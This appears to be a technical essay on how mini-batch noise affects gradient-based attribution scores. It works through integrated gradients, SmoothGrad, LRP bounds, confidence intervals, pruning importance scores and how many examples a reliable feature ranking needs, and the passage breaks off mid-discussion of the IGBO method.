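# Robustness of gradient-based attributions to mini-batch noise: the theoretical bounds and their assumptions

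## Attribution scores, mini-batches and where the noise enters

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by using derivatives of that output to compute attribution scores. These scores represent how much an input feature, a component of the model or a training example contributed to the output. A radiologist may use pixel scores to see which parts of a scan contributed to a classifier's diagnosis. An engineer may use the scores of training examples to find mislabelled ones.

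Attribution scores need to come out much the same when somebody repeats the work, but chance affects each repetition. Neural networks learn from mini-batches, small random sets of training examples, because a pass over the full data at every step would take too much computation. Many attribution procedures draw mini-batches as well. Whatever a procedure computes on a mini-batch differs a little from its value on the full data. Mini-batch noise is this difference and its effect on later results. Most theorems that bound it prove that an average error shrinks at a certain rate when the noise meets certain conditions. Users usually want something else, such as a ranking of features that would hold for another draw of mini-batches. How far the theorems can guarantee this depends on where the noise enters the scores, so the definitions come first.

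### Three scores for one function

Write f(x) for the output of a trained network on the input x, for instance its score for the class it predicts. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists the derivative of f with respect to each feature: how fast the output would rise if that feature alone rose a little. Researchers who work with images call it a saliency map. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Integrated gradients needs a second input, the baseline x′, often a black image, and averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to x:

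IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The score of feature i is thus its change from the baseline multiplied by its average derivative along the path. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) presents the three definitions together. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ + 2x₂, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), shows how much they differ. Its output is 18 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

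| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2x₁x₂ = 12 | x₁² + 2 = 6 |
| Gradient times input | 2 · 12 = 24 | 3 · 6 = 18 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 · 4 = 8 | 3 · 10/3 = 10 |

For the last row, the point on the line at position α is (2α, 3α). The partial derivative with respect to the first input is 12α² there, which averages 4 along the line. The partial derivative with respect to the second input is 4α² + 2, which averages 10/3.

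The integrated gradients add up to 18, exactly the difference between the two outputs. This property, called completeness, holds for every smooth f. The plain gradient also adds up to 18, but only by coincidence for this input, and gradient times input adds up to 42. The plain gradient and gradient times input both rank feature 1 highest, while integrated gradients ranks feature 2 highest. The rankings differ even without noise because the three scores measure different things, so a proof that one score is stable does not establish that another is.

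### The mini-batch gradient and its error

Training uses a different derivative. Let θ stand for the network's weights and ℓ(θ; z) for the loss on a training example z. The parameter gradient ∇ℓ(θ; z) is the derivative of that loss with respect to the weights. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, define the mini-batch gradient as its plain average over the B examples in the batch:

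g_B(θ) = (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, subtracts a small multiple η of g_B(θ) from the weights, draws a new batch and repeats.

The error g_B(θ) − g(θ), where g(θ) is the average over the full data, has mean zero. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) derives this with an indicator for each example that equals one if the example is in the batch and zero otherwise. Each of the n indicators has expectation B/n, so every example has weight 1/n in the expected batch average, as it does in the full average.

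Each example's gradient is g(θ) plus a deviation with covariance Σ(θ). If the B examples in a mini-batch are drawn independently, the sum of their deviations has covariance B·Σ(θ). The error of the mini-batch gradient is this sum divided by B, which divides the covariance by B² and leaves Σ(θ)/B, the 1/B law. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) gives the same argument for the typical length of the error, which falls as 1/√B, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

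The law requires only independent draws and a finite covariance. The noise need not be normal, and it may be far larger in some directions than in others. Whether its tails are light enough for the covariance to be finite is an empirical question for later. The law holds at a fixed setting of the weights. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) distinguishes the random choice of examples, whose distribution does not depend on θ, from the resulting gradient error, which does depend on θ because the examples' gradients change as the weights move. A covariance measured early in training therefore may not hold at the end.

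In practice most trainers draw without replacement, so that no example appears twice in a batch. The draws are then no longer independent. An example with an unusually large gradient can enter only once, the rest of the batch leans slightly the other way, and the errors partly cancel. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, prove the exact factor. For a examples out of n, the covariance of the batch average is

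(n − a) / (a(n − 1)) · Σ(θ)

Their proof uses the fact that the n deviations sum to zero. Multiplying the sum of the batch's deviations by itself gives two kinds of product. On average, the a products of a deviation with itself contribute a·Σ, and the a(a − 1) products of two different deviations contribute −a(a − 1)/(n − 1)·Σ, because the two kinds must cancel over the whole dataset. Adding these contributions and dividing by a² gives the factor. Wang and colleagues state the lemma at the weights that minimise the training loss, where the full gradient is zero. The same steps work at any weights if one first subtracts the full gradient from each example's gradient.

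Four examples with gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6 are enough to check the formula by hand. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 3.5. The six possible pairs have averages 1.5, 2, 3.5, 2.5, 4 and 4.5, with variance 7/6. The factor is (4 − 2)/(2 · 3) = 1/3, and a third of 3.5 is 7/6. Independent draws would have given a variance of 3.5/2 = 1.75.

At realistic sizes, the correction matters only when the batch is a sizeable part of the data. It lowers the variance by about 10 per cent for 100 examples out of 1,000, but by only a quarter of one per cent for 128 out of 50,000. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) derives the covariance for sampling with and without replacement and finds that the two agree when the dataset is much larger than the batch. *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling* (2025) notes that the variance goes to zero as the batch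 grows to the full dataset. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) makes the same replacement when it extends a theory built for fresh data to a finite dataset. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman write the correction as 1 − b/n for a batch of b, which is equivalent if one computes the per-example covariance with the divisor n − 1 instead of n.

The error vanishes at a = n only relative to the dataset at hand. If the dataset is itself a sample of patients or sentences, its own sampling error remains at any batch size. Successive batches within one pass over the data are also correlated, because an example already used cannot come up again. *Train longer, generalize better* finds this correlation much smaller than the variance of a single batch when batches are small.

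### Where the noise enters

Nothing in the last few paragraphs changes the scores 8 and 10 in the table, which involve one input, one baseline and one function and are the same every time they are computed. Likewise, a deterministic attribution of one input on a real network with fixed weights contains no mini-batch noise. Software may process 64 inputs together for speed, but each input's scores depend on that input alone, unless batch normalisation is left in training mode, which makes each output depend on the other inputs in the batch. The claim that integrated gradients is robust to mini-batch noise is therefore either trivially true or incomplete without an account of which of four ways the batch affects the score.

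The simplest way for mini-batch noise to enter is through averaging. To claim that a model generally relies more on age than on blood pressure, one averages the attribution scores over a batch of patients to estimate the average over all patients. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization* (Fouladi and Rahmani, 2026) does this in a training method called IGBO. For each input, IGBO computes a relative importance score between −1 and 1 for every feature, takes the difference between two features' scores, and averages that difference over the batch. The 1/B law applies to this average just as it does to a batch average of gradients.

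IGBO then trains the model on the result, so noise can enter by a second route. A domain expert states which of two features should matter more, and the user sets an interval for the difference. If the batch average falls outside the interval, IGBO adds a penalty proportional to the distance, and the gradient of that penalty contributes to the weight update. The penalty has a kink at the edge of the interval, where it changes from zero to a linear increase. Suppose the true average lies exactly on that edge. The penalty on the full data is zero, but about half of all batches fall outside the interval and incur a positive penalty. No batch can incur a negative penalty to offset these, so the error in the penalty has a positive mean even though the error in the batch average has mean zero.

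Mini-batch noise also affects attributions computed without a batch, because the weights come from stochastic training. Suppose the 2 in the example function is a learned weight w. Integrated gradients then gives 8 for feature 1 and 4 + 3w for feature 2. If training ends at w = 2, feature 2 ranks first, with 10 against 8. Another run on the same data, with a different sequence of mini-batches, may end at w = 1.2, and feature 1 then ranks first, with 8 against 7.6. Each attribution is exact for its own network, so a finer grid for the integral will not remove the difference.

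Finally, some methods credit the steps of training to individual examples. TracIn, in the form that Wang and colleagues give, scores a training example zᵢ for a test example z′ by going through saved checkpoints θ_t of the training run and adding up

η_t · ∇f(z′, θ_t) · ∇L(zᵢ, θ_t),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights, L is the training loss and η_t is the step size at that checkpoint. Every θ_t carries the effect of all the batches before it, so the score depends on the path of training as well as on its end. Other methods in this group draw batches again after training. LiSSA, a way of approximating influence functions (scores that estimate how a prediction would change without a given training example), runs a recursion on second derivatives that it computes from one batch after another. In the default setting of Wang and colleagues' experiments it takes 1,000 steps with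 50 examples each. Two such computations can differ even on identical weights.

### Noise of other kinds

Much of the literature on robust attribution concerns noise unrelated to mini-batches. Its theorems are easy to mistake for results about mini-batch noise because they also bound how much a gradient-based score can change.

SmoothGrad deliberately adds noise to the input. In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) define it for a network with fixed parameters as the average of the input gradients over several copies of the input, each with added normal noise of standard deviation σ. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) use the exact expectation, which is the limit of infinitely many copies. They prove that if |f| never exceeds F, the SmoothGrad maps of two inputs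 differ by at most 2F/σ² times the distance between the inputs. If the output is a probability, F is 1. With σ = 0.2 the constant is then 50, so moving the input by 0.01 changes the map by at most 0.5.

Seo and colleagues dispute that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. They expand it in a Taylor series and obtain the ordinary input gradient plus terms in higher derivatives, with no separate term for smoothing. Carried to all orders, however, their series is the expansion of a Gaussian blur of the gradient, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. Blurring does not always make a map less sensitive. For the function in the table, SmoothGrad gives 12 and 6 + σ². The noise only adds a constant to one score, so the map is exactly as sensitive to changes in the input as before. The theorem does not apply to this function, which is unbounded and therefore has no bound F.

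Experimental results are also mixed. Wang and colleagues attacked images with small changes meant to distort the attribution map, using 50 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. On ImageNet, the cosine distance between the maps before and after the attack, accumulated over attack strengths, was 0.49 with SmoothGrad and 0.93 without smoothing. On CIFAR-10, which has small images, the accumulated rank correlation was slightly worse with smoothing, at 1.67 compared with 1.85.

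Researchers usually study input perturbations because of such attacks. Wang and Kong prove that if the map is close to linear around x, a small input change of length ε moves the map by at most ξ·ε, where ξ is the largest singular value of the map's derivative matrix. For the input gradient in the table, ξ is 8, so a change of length 0.1 moves the map by at most roughly 0.8.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, drop the assumption of linearity. They define h(x) as the average attribution over a ball of radius r around the input x. When the input moves by up to ε, the ball moves with it. The region shared by the old and new balls contributes equally to both averages, so any change in h comes from the volume V_U that lies in one ball but outside the other. If no attribution has a norm greater than M and a whole ball has volume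 V_S, then h changes by at most s = M·V_U/V_S. Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine between the old and new smoothed attributions is at least ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + s²). If s is half of ‖h‖, this lower bound is about 0.894.

The formula describes a shift at right angles to h. A shift of the same length that also points somewhat backwards opens a wider angle, with cosine √(1 − s²/‖h‖²), which is 0.866 here. If only the length of the shift is known, this second figure is the safe one. Either way, the guarantee is worst-case and covers every change of the input up to ε, including one that an attacker picks. In their tests on an ordinarily trained network, smoothing raised the rank correlation of integrated gradients under attack from 0.17 to 0.38. On a network already trained for stable attributions, smoothing lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45.

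Another source of noise is the roughness of the gradient along the integration path. In deep networks the derivative can jump between nearby points on the line, and integrated gradients adds up all the jumps. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages the method over many baselines spread evenly along the line. It shows that this is equivalent to multiplying the derivative at position α by α, so points near the original baseline count for little. It then models the derivative as a smooth signal plus white noise, meaning noise that is uncorrelated between any two points, however close. Under that model, the variance of a score falls to ∫₀¹α²dα = 1/3 of its former value.

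The calculation is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumed noise model. For a fixed network, the derivative along the path is deterministic, and its values at neighbouring points are usually similar. Kamalov and colleagues test the theorem by adding artificial white noise to the gradients of three toy functions. They obtain ratios of 0.334 to 0.339, which confirms the integral but does not test the noise model.

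The weighting also changes the score. Where the derivative is constant, it halves the score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 0.58 of its old value, so the noise grows by 15 per cent relative to the score. The weighted scores also no longer satisfy completeness. In the example function, the scores of 8 and 10 both become 6, which removes the ranking. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) deals with the same roughness by changing the path, moving only the features with the smallest derivatives at each step.

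All of these results hold the network fixed. In the SmoothGrad theorem and the certificate, only the input varies. In the path theorem, the input is fixed too, and the random term represents roughness along the line. Changing the mini-batch changes either the weights, with the input fixed, or which inputs are averaged.

Take a classifier whose output f is the probability of a disease, and a second network whose output on every input is 1 − f. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so both networks satisfy the SmoothGrad theorem with the same constant, and their SmoothGrad maps are exact opposites. A bound on how one network's map varies between inputs puts no limit on how far two networks' maps differ on the same input. (Smoothing might still narrow the gap between separately trained networks in practice, which takes experiments on such networks to find out.)

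### Four questions for a robustness theorem

Fouladi and Rahmani list robustness to gradient noise among the properties they prove for IGBO. That phrase leaves much unspecified, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every theorem that claims such robustness.

A stability claim may concern the mini-batch gradient, the weights at the end of training, an average score, the score of one input or the order of two features. Stability of one does not guarantee stability of the next. In the example with the learned weight, a fall from 10 to 7.6 in one score reversed the order of the features.

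Attributions can change because of a new batch of inputs, a new training run or an attacker's change to a pixel. A robustness proof allows for some of these sources of noise and holds the rest constant, so its bound covers only the ones it allows for.

An attribution can be stable on average, with high probability or in the worst case. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples have a score of 1 and the others a score of 0, so that the true mean is 0.1. For a batch of 100 drawn without replacement, the standard deviation of the batch mean is 0.028. By Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to bound the probability of a large error, the error exceeds 0.1 in at most about 8 per cent of batches. But the worst batch contains all 100 of the high scores, and its error is 0.9. Reducing the batch size to 25 roughly doubles the standard deviation, to 0.059, but leaves the worst error at 0.9.

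The variance of an average over a batch of size B falls as 1/B, and its typical error falls as 1/√B. SmoothGrad's sampling error falls as the number of noisy copies grows, and the user chooses that number independently of B. In the example with the learned weight, computing the attributions more carefully does not reduce the gap between the two training runs.

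## Averaging attributions over a batch of examples

Suppose a hospital has a trained network with fixed weights and wants to know how much its predictions depend on age across all its patients. It computes the attribution score of age for B patients drawn independently and takes the mean. If the scores have mean μ and standard deviation s over all patients, the 1/B law gives the batch mean a variance of s²/B. The square root is the standard error of the mean:

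SE = s/√B

If attribution scores have a standard deviation of s = 0.3 across patients, the average over 32 patients has a standard error of 0.053. The network affects the standard error only through s, so a deep network whose scores vary little between patients needs fewer patients for the same standard error than a simple network whose scores vary a lot.

### Two intervals for one mean

The standard error gives the typical size of the error, but a user usually wants an interval that contains μ with a stated probability. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent draws is approximately normal, so it lies within 1.96 standard errors of μ about 95 per cent of the time. In the example, the interval is the mean ±0.10.

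Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, replaces s with the range of the scores. Let r be the width of that range and Z the deviation of one score from μ. Hoeffding showed that the expected value of exp(λZ) is at most exp(λ²r²/8) for every λ. For B independent scores these expected values multiply, so the expected value of exp(λ · sum of deviations) is at most exp(Bλ²r²/8). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the sum exceeds Bt by exp(−λBt + Bλ²r²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4t/r². Adding the same bound for errors in the other direction gives

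P(|mean − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Bt²/r²)

For scores in [−1, 1], r = 2, so setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives √(2 ln 40 / B), which is 0.48 for 32 patients. Bernstein's inequality falls between the two methods because it requires both the range and a known upper limit on s.

| Patients | Normal approximation, s = 0.3 | Bernstein, s = 0.3 | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±0.10 | ±0.24 | ±0.48 |
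| 128 | ±0.05 | ±0.09 | ±0.24 |
| 738 | ±0.02 | ±0.03 | ±0.10 |

Most of the gap between ±0.10 and ±0.48 comes from not knowing s. With a range of [−1, 1], half the patients could score −1 and half could score 1, which would make s equal to 1 and the normal approximation ±0.35. The rest of the gap comes from slack in Hoeffding's inequality.

Hoeffding's interval holds for every batch size if the draws are independent and the assumed range is correct. The normal interval also requires a finite variance, a good estimate of s and a batch large enough for the central limit theorem to apply. Suppose that pregnancy has a score of 1 for one patient in a hundred and 0 for everyone else, so μ is 0.01. About 72 per cent of batches of 32 contain no such patient. In those batches the estimate of s is 0 and the interval shrinks to the point 0. A nominal 95 per cent interval therefore misses μ in at least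 72 per cent of batches.

Raw attributions have no natural range, but some methods give them one. In IGBO, Fouladi and Rahmani divide a feature's attribution at each time step of a patient's record by the sum of the absolute attributions of all features, so the resulting relative importance scores lie in [−1, 1]. The difference between two features' scores also lies in [−1, 1], rather than [−2, 2], because their absolute values add up to at most 1. The ±0.48 therefore applies unchanged to the batch average of this difference.

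### A range for layer-wise relevance propagation

Without such division, the range has to be derived from the network. For the input gradient, the available bound is a product of the sizes of all the layers' weights, which can be very large. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive ranges for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores instead. LRP starts with a score of 1 at the output and moves back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs according to what they contributed to its activation. In the variant LRP-β, the positive contributions together receive 1 + β times the neuron's score and the negative ones −β times. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, their shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for β = 0, and 1.5, 0.5 and −1 for β = 1, adding up to 1 in both cases.

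With β = 0 no share is negative, so every score at the input lies between 0 and 1, and r = 1. For β above zero and a network of n layers, Binder and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that

r = 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

They put these constants into Hoeffding's inequality. The error of an average over m independent samples falls as 1/√m, as it does for gradients, but the constant no longer depends on the weights.

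The value of r depends on depth, and for ten layers with β = 1 it is 786,432. Tracking the positive and negative scores together tightens the bound to (1 + 2β)ⁿ for n layers, because each layer multiplies their combined absolute total by at most 1 + 2β. This bound also falls smoothly to 1 as β goes to 0, where the published formula jumps. But it is still 59,049 for the same network, and Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 640 billion samples for an interval of ±0.1. In practice, only β = 0 gives a usable guarantee.

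Even there the guarantee is weak for single pixels. At m = 100 it is ±0.14 for each score, but the scores for an image with 150,000 input values sum to 1, so they average less than 0.00001. The bound is more useful for regions. The scores inside any fixed region also add up to between 0 and 1, so the same bound applies to their sum. If a lung has 40 per cent of the total on average, ±0.14 is informative.

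Another variant, LRP-γ, increases each positive contribution by γ times its value, then divides every contribution by the new total. If γ is small, positive and negative terms can nearly cancel. With γ = 0, contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9 add up to 0.1 and produce shares of 30, 10 and −39. With γ = 100, the shares are 0.76, 0.25 and −0.01. The theorem for this variant therefore assumes that, at every neuron with any positive contributions, the negative ones total less than √γ times the positive ones. Binder and colleagues did not check whether their test networks met this assumption.

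Their experiments used variants of one image at a time. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made two sets of m copies with random noise or colour changes, averaged the attribution maps in each set and measured the distance between the two averages. On ResNet-50, with m = 25 noisy copies, the median distance was 447 times larger for the squared gradient than for LRP-β with β = 0.

Most of that factor is a difference in units. When Binder and colleagues rescaled every average map to length 1, the ratio fell to 2.2, and with β = 1 it was 1.0. Their theorem does not cover rescaled maps. On a Swin transformer, the rescaled averages of the squared gradient agreed better than those of LRP-γ, with ratios of 0.3 to 0.4. LRP averages therefore converge faster by a moderate factor for β = 0, but whether they do for the other variants depends on the network.

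The average in these experiments estimates the expected map of one photograph under one kind of distortion, while the hospital averages over different patients. For LRP-β, the theorem also applies to the hospital's average, because its proof requires only independent draws and a range that holds for every input. For LRP-γ, it would apply only if every patient satisfied the premise.

### Processing before or after averaging

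An analyst who cares about the size of an effect but not its direction may take the absolute value of the mean score. If a feature has no average effect (μ = 0) and the error is normal, the expected result is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard errors, or about 0.042 in the example with 32 patients. Averaging the results from many batches of 32 brings the figure closer to 0.042, not to zero, so only larger batches reduce this bias. The bias shrinks quickly as μ moves away from zero, and is less than 0.02 standard errors when μ is two standard errors from zero.

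Taking the absolute value of each patient's score before averaging avoids this bias but measures something else. Two patients with scores of 0.4 and −0.4 have a mean of 0 and a mean absolute value of 0.4. The second figure is an ordinary average of quantities between 0 and 1, so it is unbiased at every batch size, and Hoeffding's interval for it is half as wide, ±0.24 for 32 patients. (If each patient's score is itself a noisy estimate, as with SmoothGrad, the absolute value picks up a bias that no number of patients removes.)

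Squares work in a similar way, except that the bias does not depend on μ or on normality. Suppose w is a weight, g the full-data gradient of the loss with respect to it, and σ² the variance of that gradient between examples. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so the square of a mini-batch gradient times the weight has the expected value

w²g² + w²σ²/B

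Multiplying the average gradients from two independent batches, instead of squaring one average, removes the second term. The errors in the two averages are independent and cancel on average, although a single product may be negative.

Division can cause larger errors than a bias. If a feature's mean score is 8 and the only other feature has −7.9, dividing by the sum gives a share of 80. If the second score changes to −8.1, the share becomes −80. When the sum has normal noise, the ratio has no finite variance, so the formula s/√B does not apply. Dividing by absolute attributions, as IGBO does, keeps the result bounded but leaves a jump at zero. A patient whose only attribution is 0.001 gets a share of almost exactly 1, and one with −0.001 gets almost exactly −1. The small constant that Fouladi and Rahmani add to the denominator, for instance 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero but is far too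 small to smooth out this jump.

IGBO divides each feature's attribution by the patient's total, then averages these shares across patients. Suppose one patient has attributions of 8 and 2 for two features, and another has 0.01 and 0.09. The first feature's shares are 0.8 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.45. Adding up the attributions across patients before dividing gives 8.01/10.1, or about 0.79. Both figures are legitimate summaries, but the first gives the two patients equal weight even though the network's attributions for the second are almost zero.

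| Computation | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Absolute value of the mean score | Size of the net effect, biased upwards near zero |
| Mean of the absolute scores | Typical size of the effect, whatever its direction |
| Square of the mean gradient | g² + σ²/B |
| Mean of the squared gradients | g² + σ² |
| Ratio of the mean attributions | Share of all attribution in the population |
| Mean of the ratios | Share for the average example |

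Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, also process each input's gradients before averaging. To trace which neurons in a language model are behind a behaviour, they alter one neuron and measure the length of the resulting change in the gradient of the model's summed outputs, divided by the gradient's original length. They then average these ratios over nearby inputs. Because a length is never negative, changes in opposite directions cannot cancel. In their test on GPT-2 Large, they used 256 points around a single embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model. More points would make the average more precise, but it would still describe only one prompt.

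### Importance scores for pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing the parts that contribute least, and many pruning methods estimate those contributions from mini-batches. For example, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) approximates the squared change in the loss after removing a weight w by (g·w)², where g is the gradient averaged over a mini-batch. It then averages these squares over several mini-batches, using 30 batches of 256 images for ImageNet.

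By the formula above, the expected score is w²(g² + σ²/B). Using 300 mini-batches instead of 30 would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the σ²/B term. In a fully trained network, the full-data gradient g is close to zero, so this term accounts for nearly all of the score. If Molchanov and colleagues had computed the gradient on the full data, almost every weight would have had a score near zero. They are aware of this and interpret their score as an estimate of the gradient's variance, which they relate to the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the data constrain a parameter. The scores also worked well on ImageNet, where their correlation with the measured effect of removal exceeded 93 per cent. Removing 30 per cent of the parameters of a ResNet-101 reduced accuracy by 0.02 per cent.

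So a bias relative to one target can be useful for another, but it makes the definition of importance depend on the batch size. Suppose two weights both equal 1, the first with g = 1 and σ² = 10 and the second with g = 0 and σ² = 200. With batches of 128, the expected scores are 1.08 and 1.56, so the pruning method removes the first weight. With batches of 256, they are 1.04 and 0.78, so it removes the second.

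SNIP, which prunes a network before training, scores each weight by the absolute value of a mini-batch gradient times the weight, so its scores have the upward bias near zero. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *One-shot Network Pruning at Initialization with Discriminative Image Patches*, replaced the random images in those mini-batches with patches typical of each class. After SNIP had removed 95 per cent of a ResNet-50's weights, accuracy was 48.1 per cent with the patches and 36.4 per cent with random images. For GraSP, a related method, the patches lowered accuracy from 61.8 to 60.0 per cent.

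A standard error does not cover such differences, because it describes variation between samples from one population, and new kinds of images change μ itself. The same applies to language models. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) evaluated popular pruning methods on 24 datasets and found that the calibration set, the examples used to compute the scores, greatly affects the results.

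Attributions also vary when the examples are redrawn from the same population, and a single run does not show by how much. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that scores attention heads, components that move information between tokens, by masking them on 384 to 768 examples. It draws all the examples with one fixed random seed, which lets other researchers reproduce the scores exactly but does not show how much the scores would change with another seed.

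In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) scored each head in four small language models by how much the loss rises when the head's average output replaces its actual output. These are ablation scores, not gradients, but averaging works the same way for them. For each seed, Mishra drew 128 new worked solutions to school mathematics problems, recomputed the scores, pruned the model and tested it. The choice of solutions was the only random step.

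Mishra compared scores based on the loss over the model's reasoning with scores based on the loss over its final answer. On one model with seven billion parameters, using the reasoning loss instead of the answer loss changed accuracy by −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points for three seeds. The mean difference is −1.1 points, with a standard error of about 12, so we can't tell from three seeds which is better. Mishra also calls the result unresolved.

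Smaller components were even harder to score. Mishra computed the importance of single neurons separately on each half of the calibration set, and the rank correlation between the halves was 0.059. It was 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. A larger calibration set might not help with single neurons, because their median effect on the loss, 0.000024, was below the 0.0001 that he attributes to rounding in the computation.

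Attribution scores can be reproducible and still be poor. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scoring by the final answer assigned 97 per cent of all importance to the same head in all five draws. Yet pruning by these scores left the model 27.6 points less accurate than pruning by the reasoning scores. The model's reasoning already contained its answer, so the loss on the final answer was close to zero and carried almost no information about which heads mattered. The scores put the other heads in a nearly arbitrary order.

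### Averages that fit no example

An average attribution can be precise, unbiased and based on the right loss, yet not describe any individual example. Let a network's output be x₁·x₂, where x₁ is the dose of a drug and x₂ is 1 for half the patients and −1 for the other half. The input gradient for the dose is x₂. Its mean is 0, and with 10,000 patients the 95 per cent interval is ±0.02. But the dose affects the output equally strongly for every patient, raising it for half of them and lowering it for the other half. A larger batch shrinks the standard error but leaves s, the standard deviation across patients, at 1, so reporting only the mean and its standard error hides the effect. Reporting s or the mean absolute gradient would reveal it.

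Fouladi and Rahmani's requirement on a network can have the same problem because it applies to the expected difference between two features' scores. Suppose a doctor specifies that age should score higher than blood pressure by between 0.1 and 0.3. If the difference is 0.8 for half the patients and −0.4 for the rest, the mean is 0.2, so the penalty on the full data is zero. Yet no patient's difference lies in the interval, and for half of them blood pressure scores higher than age. Computing the penalty for each patient before averaging would give an average penalty of 0.5.

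## When the ranking of features can be trusted

People who compute average attributions often want to rank features, for example to learn whether a network relies more on age or on blood pressure. The ranking can be wrong even when the errors in both scores are small. Suppose the true mean scores are 0.31 for age and 0.30 for blood pressure, and each batch mean has a standard error of 0.01. Each score is accurate to about 3 per cent, but if the two errors are independent, 24 per cent of batches rank blood pressure first. Now suppose the true means are 0.5 and 0.1 and the standard errors are 0.1. The scores are much less accurate, but fewer than 1 batch in 400 reverses the order.

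How far the order of two features can be trusted depends on the size of the margin (the gap between their true means) relative to the error in the estimated gap.

### How many examples an order needs

For each patient, subtract the second feature's score from the first. The mean of these differences over all patients is the margin. Let s be their standard deviation. Over a batch of B patients, the mean difference is approximately normal with standard error s/√B, so it has the right sign with probability Φ(margin · √B/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ reaches 0.95 at z = 1.645. Ordering the two features correctly with 95 per cent probability therefore requires

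B ≥ (1.645 · s/margin)²

If the margin is 0.1 s, this gives 271 patients. Halving the margin quadruples the number. If the margin is zero, the two features have no true order, and each possible order appears in about half of all batches, however large they are.

The s in this formula is the standard deviation of the differences between the two features' scores, so it depends on how the scores vary together. Fouladi and Rahmani give the variance of the difference as Var(H_u) + Var(H_v) − 2Cov(H_u, H_v), where H_u and H_v are the two features' scores on one example. If each feature's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the margin is 0.05, the formula gives 195 patients for uncorrelated scores, 39 for a correlation of 0.8 and 351 for a correlation of −0.8. Negative correlations are common when scores are shares of a total, because a larger share for one feature leaves less for the others.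 With only two features and no negative attributions, the shares add up to 1 and their correlation is exactly −1.

Ten features form 45 pairs, any of which could be ranked in the wrong order. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among them. If each pair is wrong with probability at most 0.05/45, the probability of any mistake is at most 0.05, even if the scores are correlated. The cut-off rises from 1.645 to 3.06 standard errors. If every margin is at least 0.1 s, a batch of 936 patients is then enough.

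This requirement is stricter than necessary if the only goal is to get the complete order right. If each feature's estimated mean is higher than that of the next feature in the true order, the other 36 pairs must also be ordered correctly. The 0.05 can therefore be divided among nine pairs instead of 45, which lowers the requirement to 645.

| Smallest margin | One pair | Complete order of ten features | All 45 pairs, Bonferroni |
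|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 11 | 26 | 38 |
| 0.2 s | 68 | 162 | 234 |
| 0.1 s | 271 | 645 | 936 |
| 0.05 s | 1,083 | 2,579 | 3,743 |

These figures help with planning, but an analyst who has collected the data sees only the estimated gap. With 271 patients and a true margin of 0.1 s, the order is right in 95 per cent of batches, but the estimated gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors in only half of them, because it averages 1.645 standard errors. Raising that half to 80 per cent takes 619 patients.

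Picking the largest gap between scores and testing it as if it were the only one is also misleading. If ten equally important features have independent scores with equal variance, at least one pair will differ by more than 1.96 standard errors about 63 per cent of the time.

### How IGBO builds a graph of importance

Fouladi and Rahmani turn such comparisons into a graph, which IGBO imposes on a model during training. Each feature is a node, and an arrow u → v means that u matters more than v. An expert can supply the arrows, or IGBO can take them from a trained network. In the second case, it computes s_u, the mean relative importance of feature u in a batch, for several batches. It draws the arrow u → v if the estimated probability that s_u exceeds s_v is greater than a chosen α. To get this estimate, it divides the average of s_u − s_v across batches by the standard deviation of that difference,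 then applies Φ, the standard normal distribution function, to the result.

The justification starts from a central-limit lemma. For a large batch of n independent examples, s_u is approximately normal with mean μ_u and variance Var(H_u)/n. The difference between two batch means is also approximately normal, with standard deviation σ_uv = s/√n.

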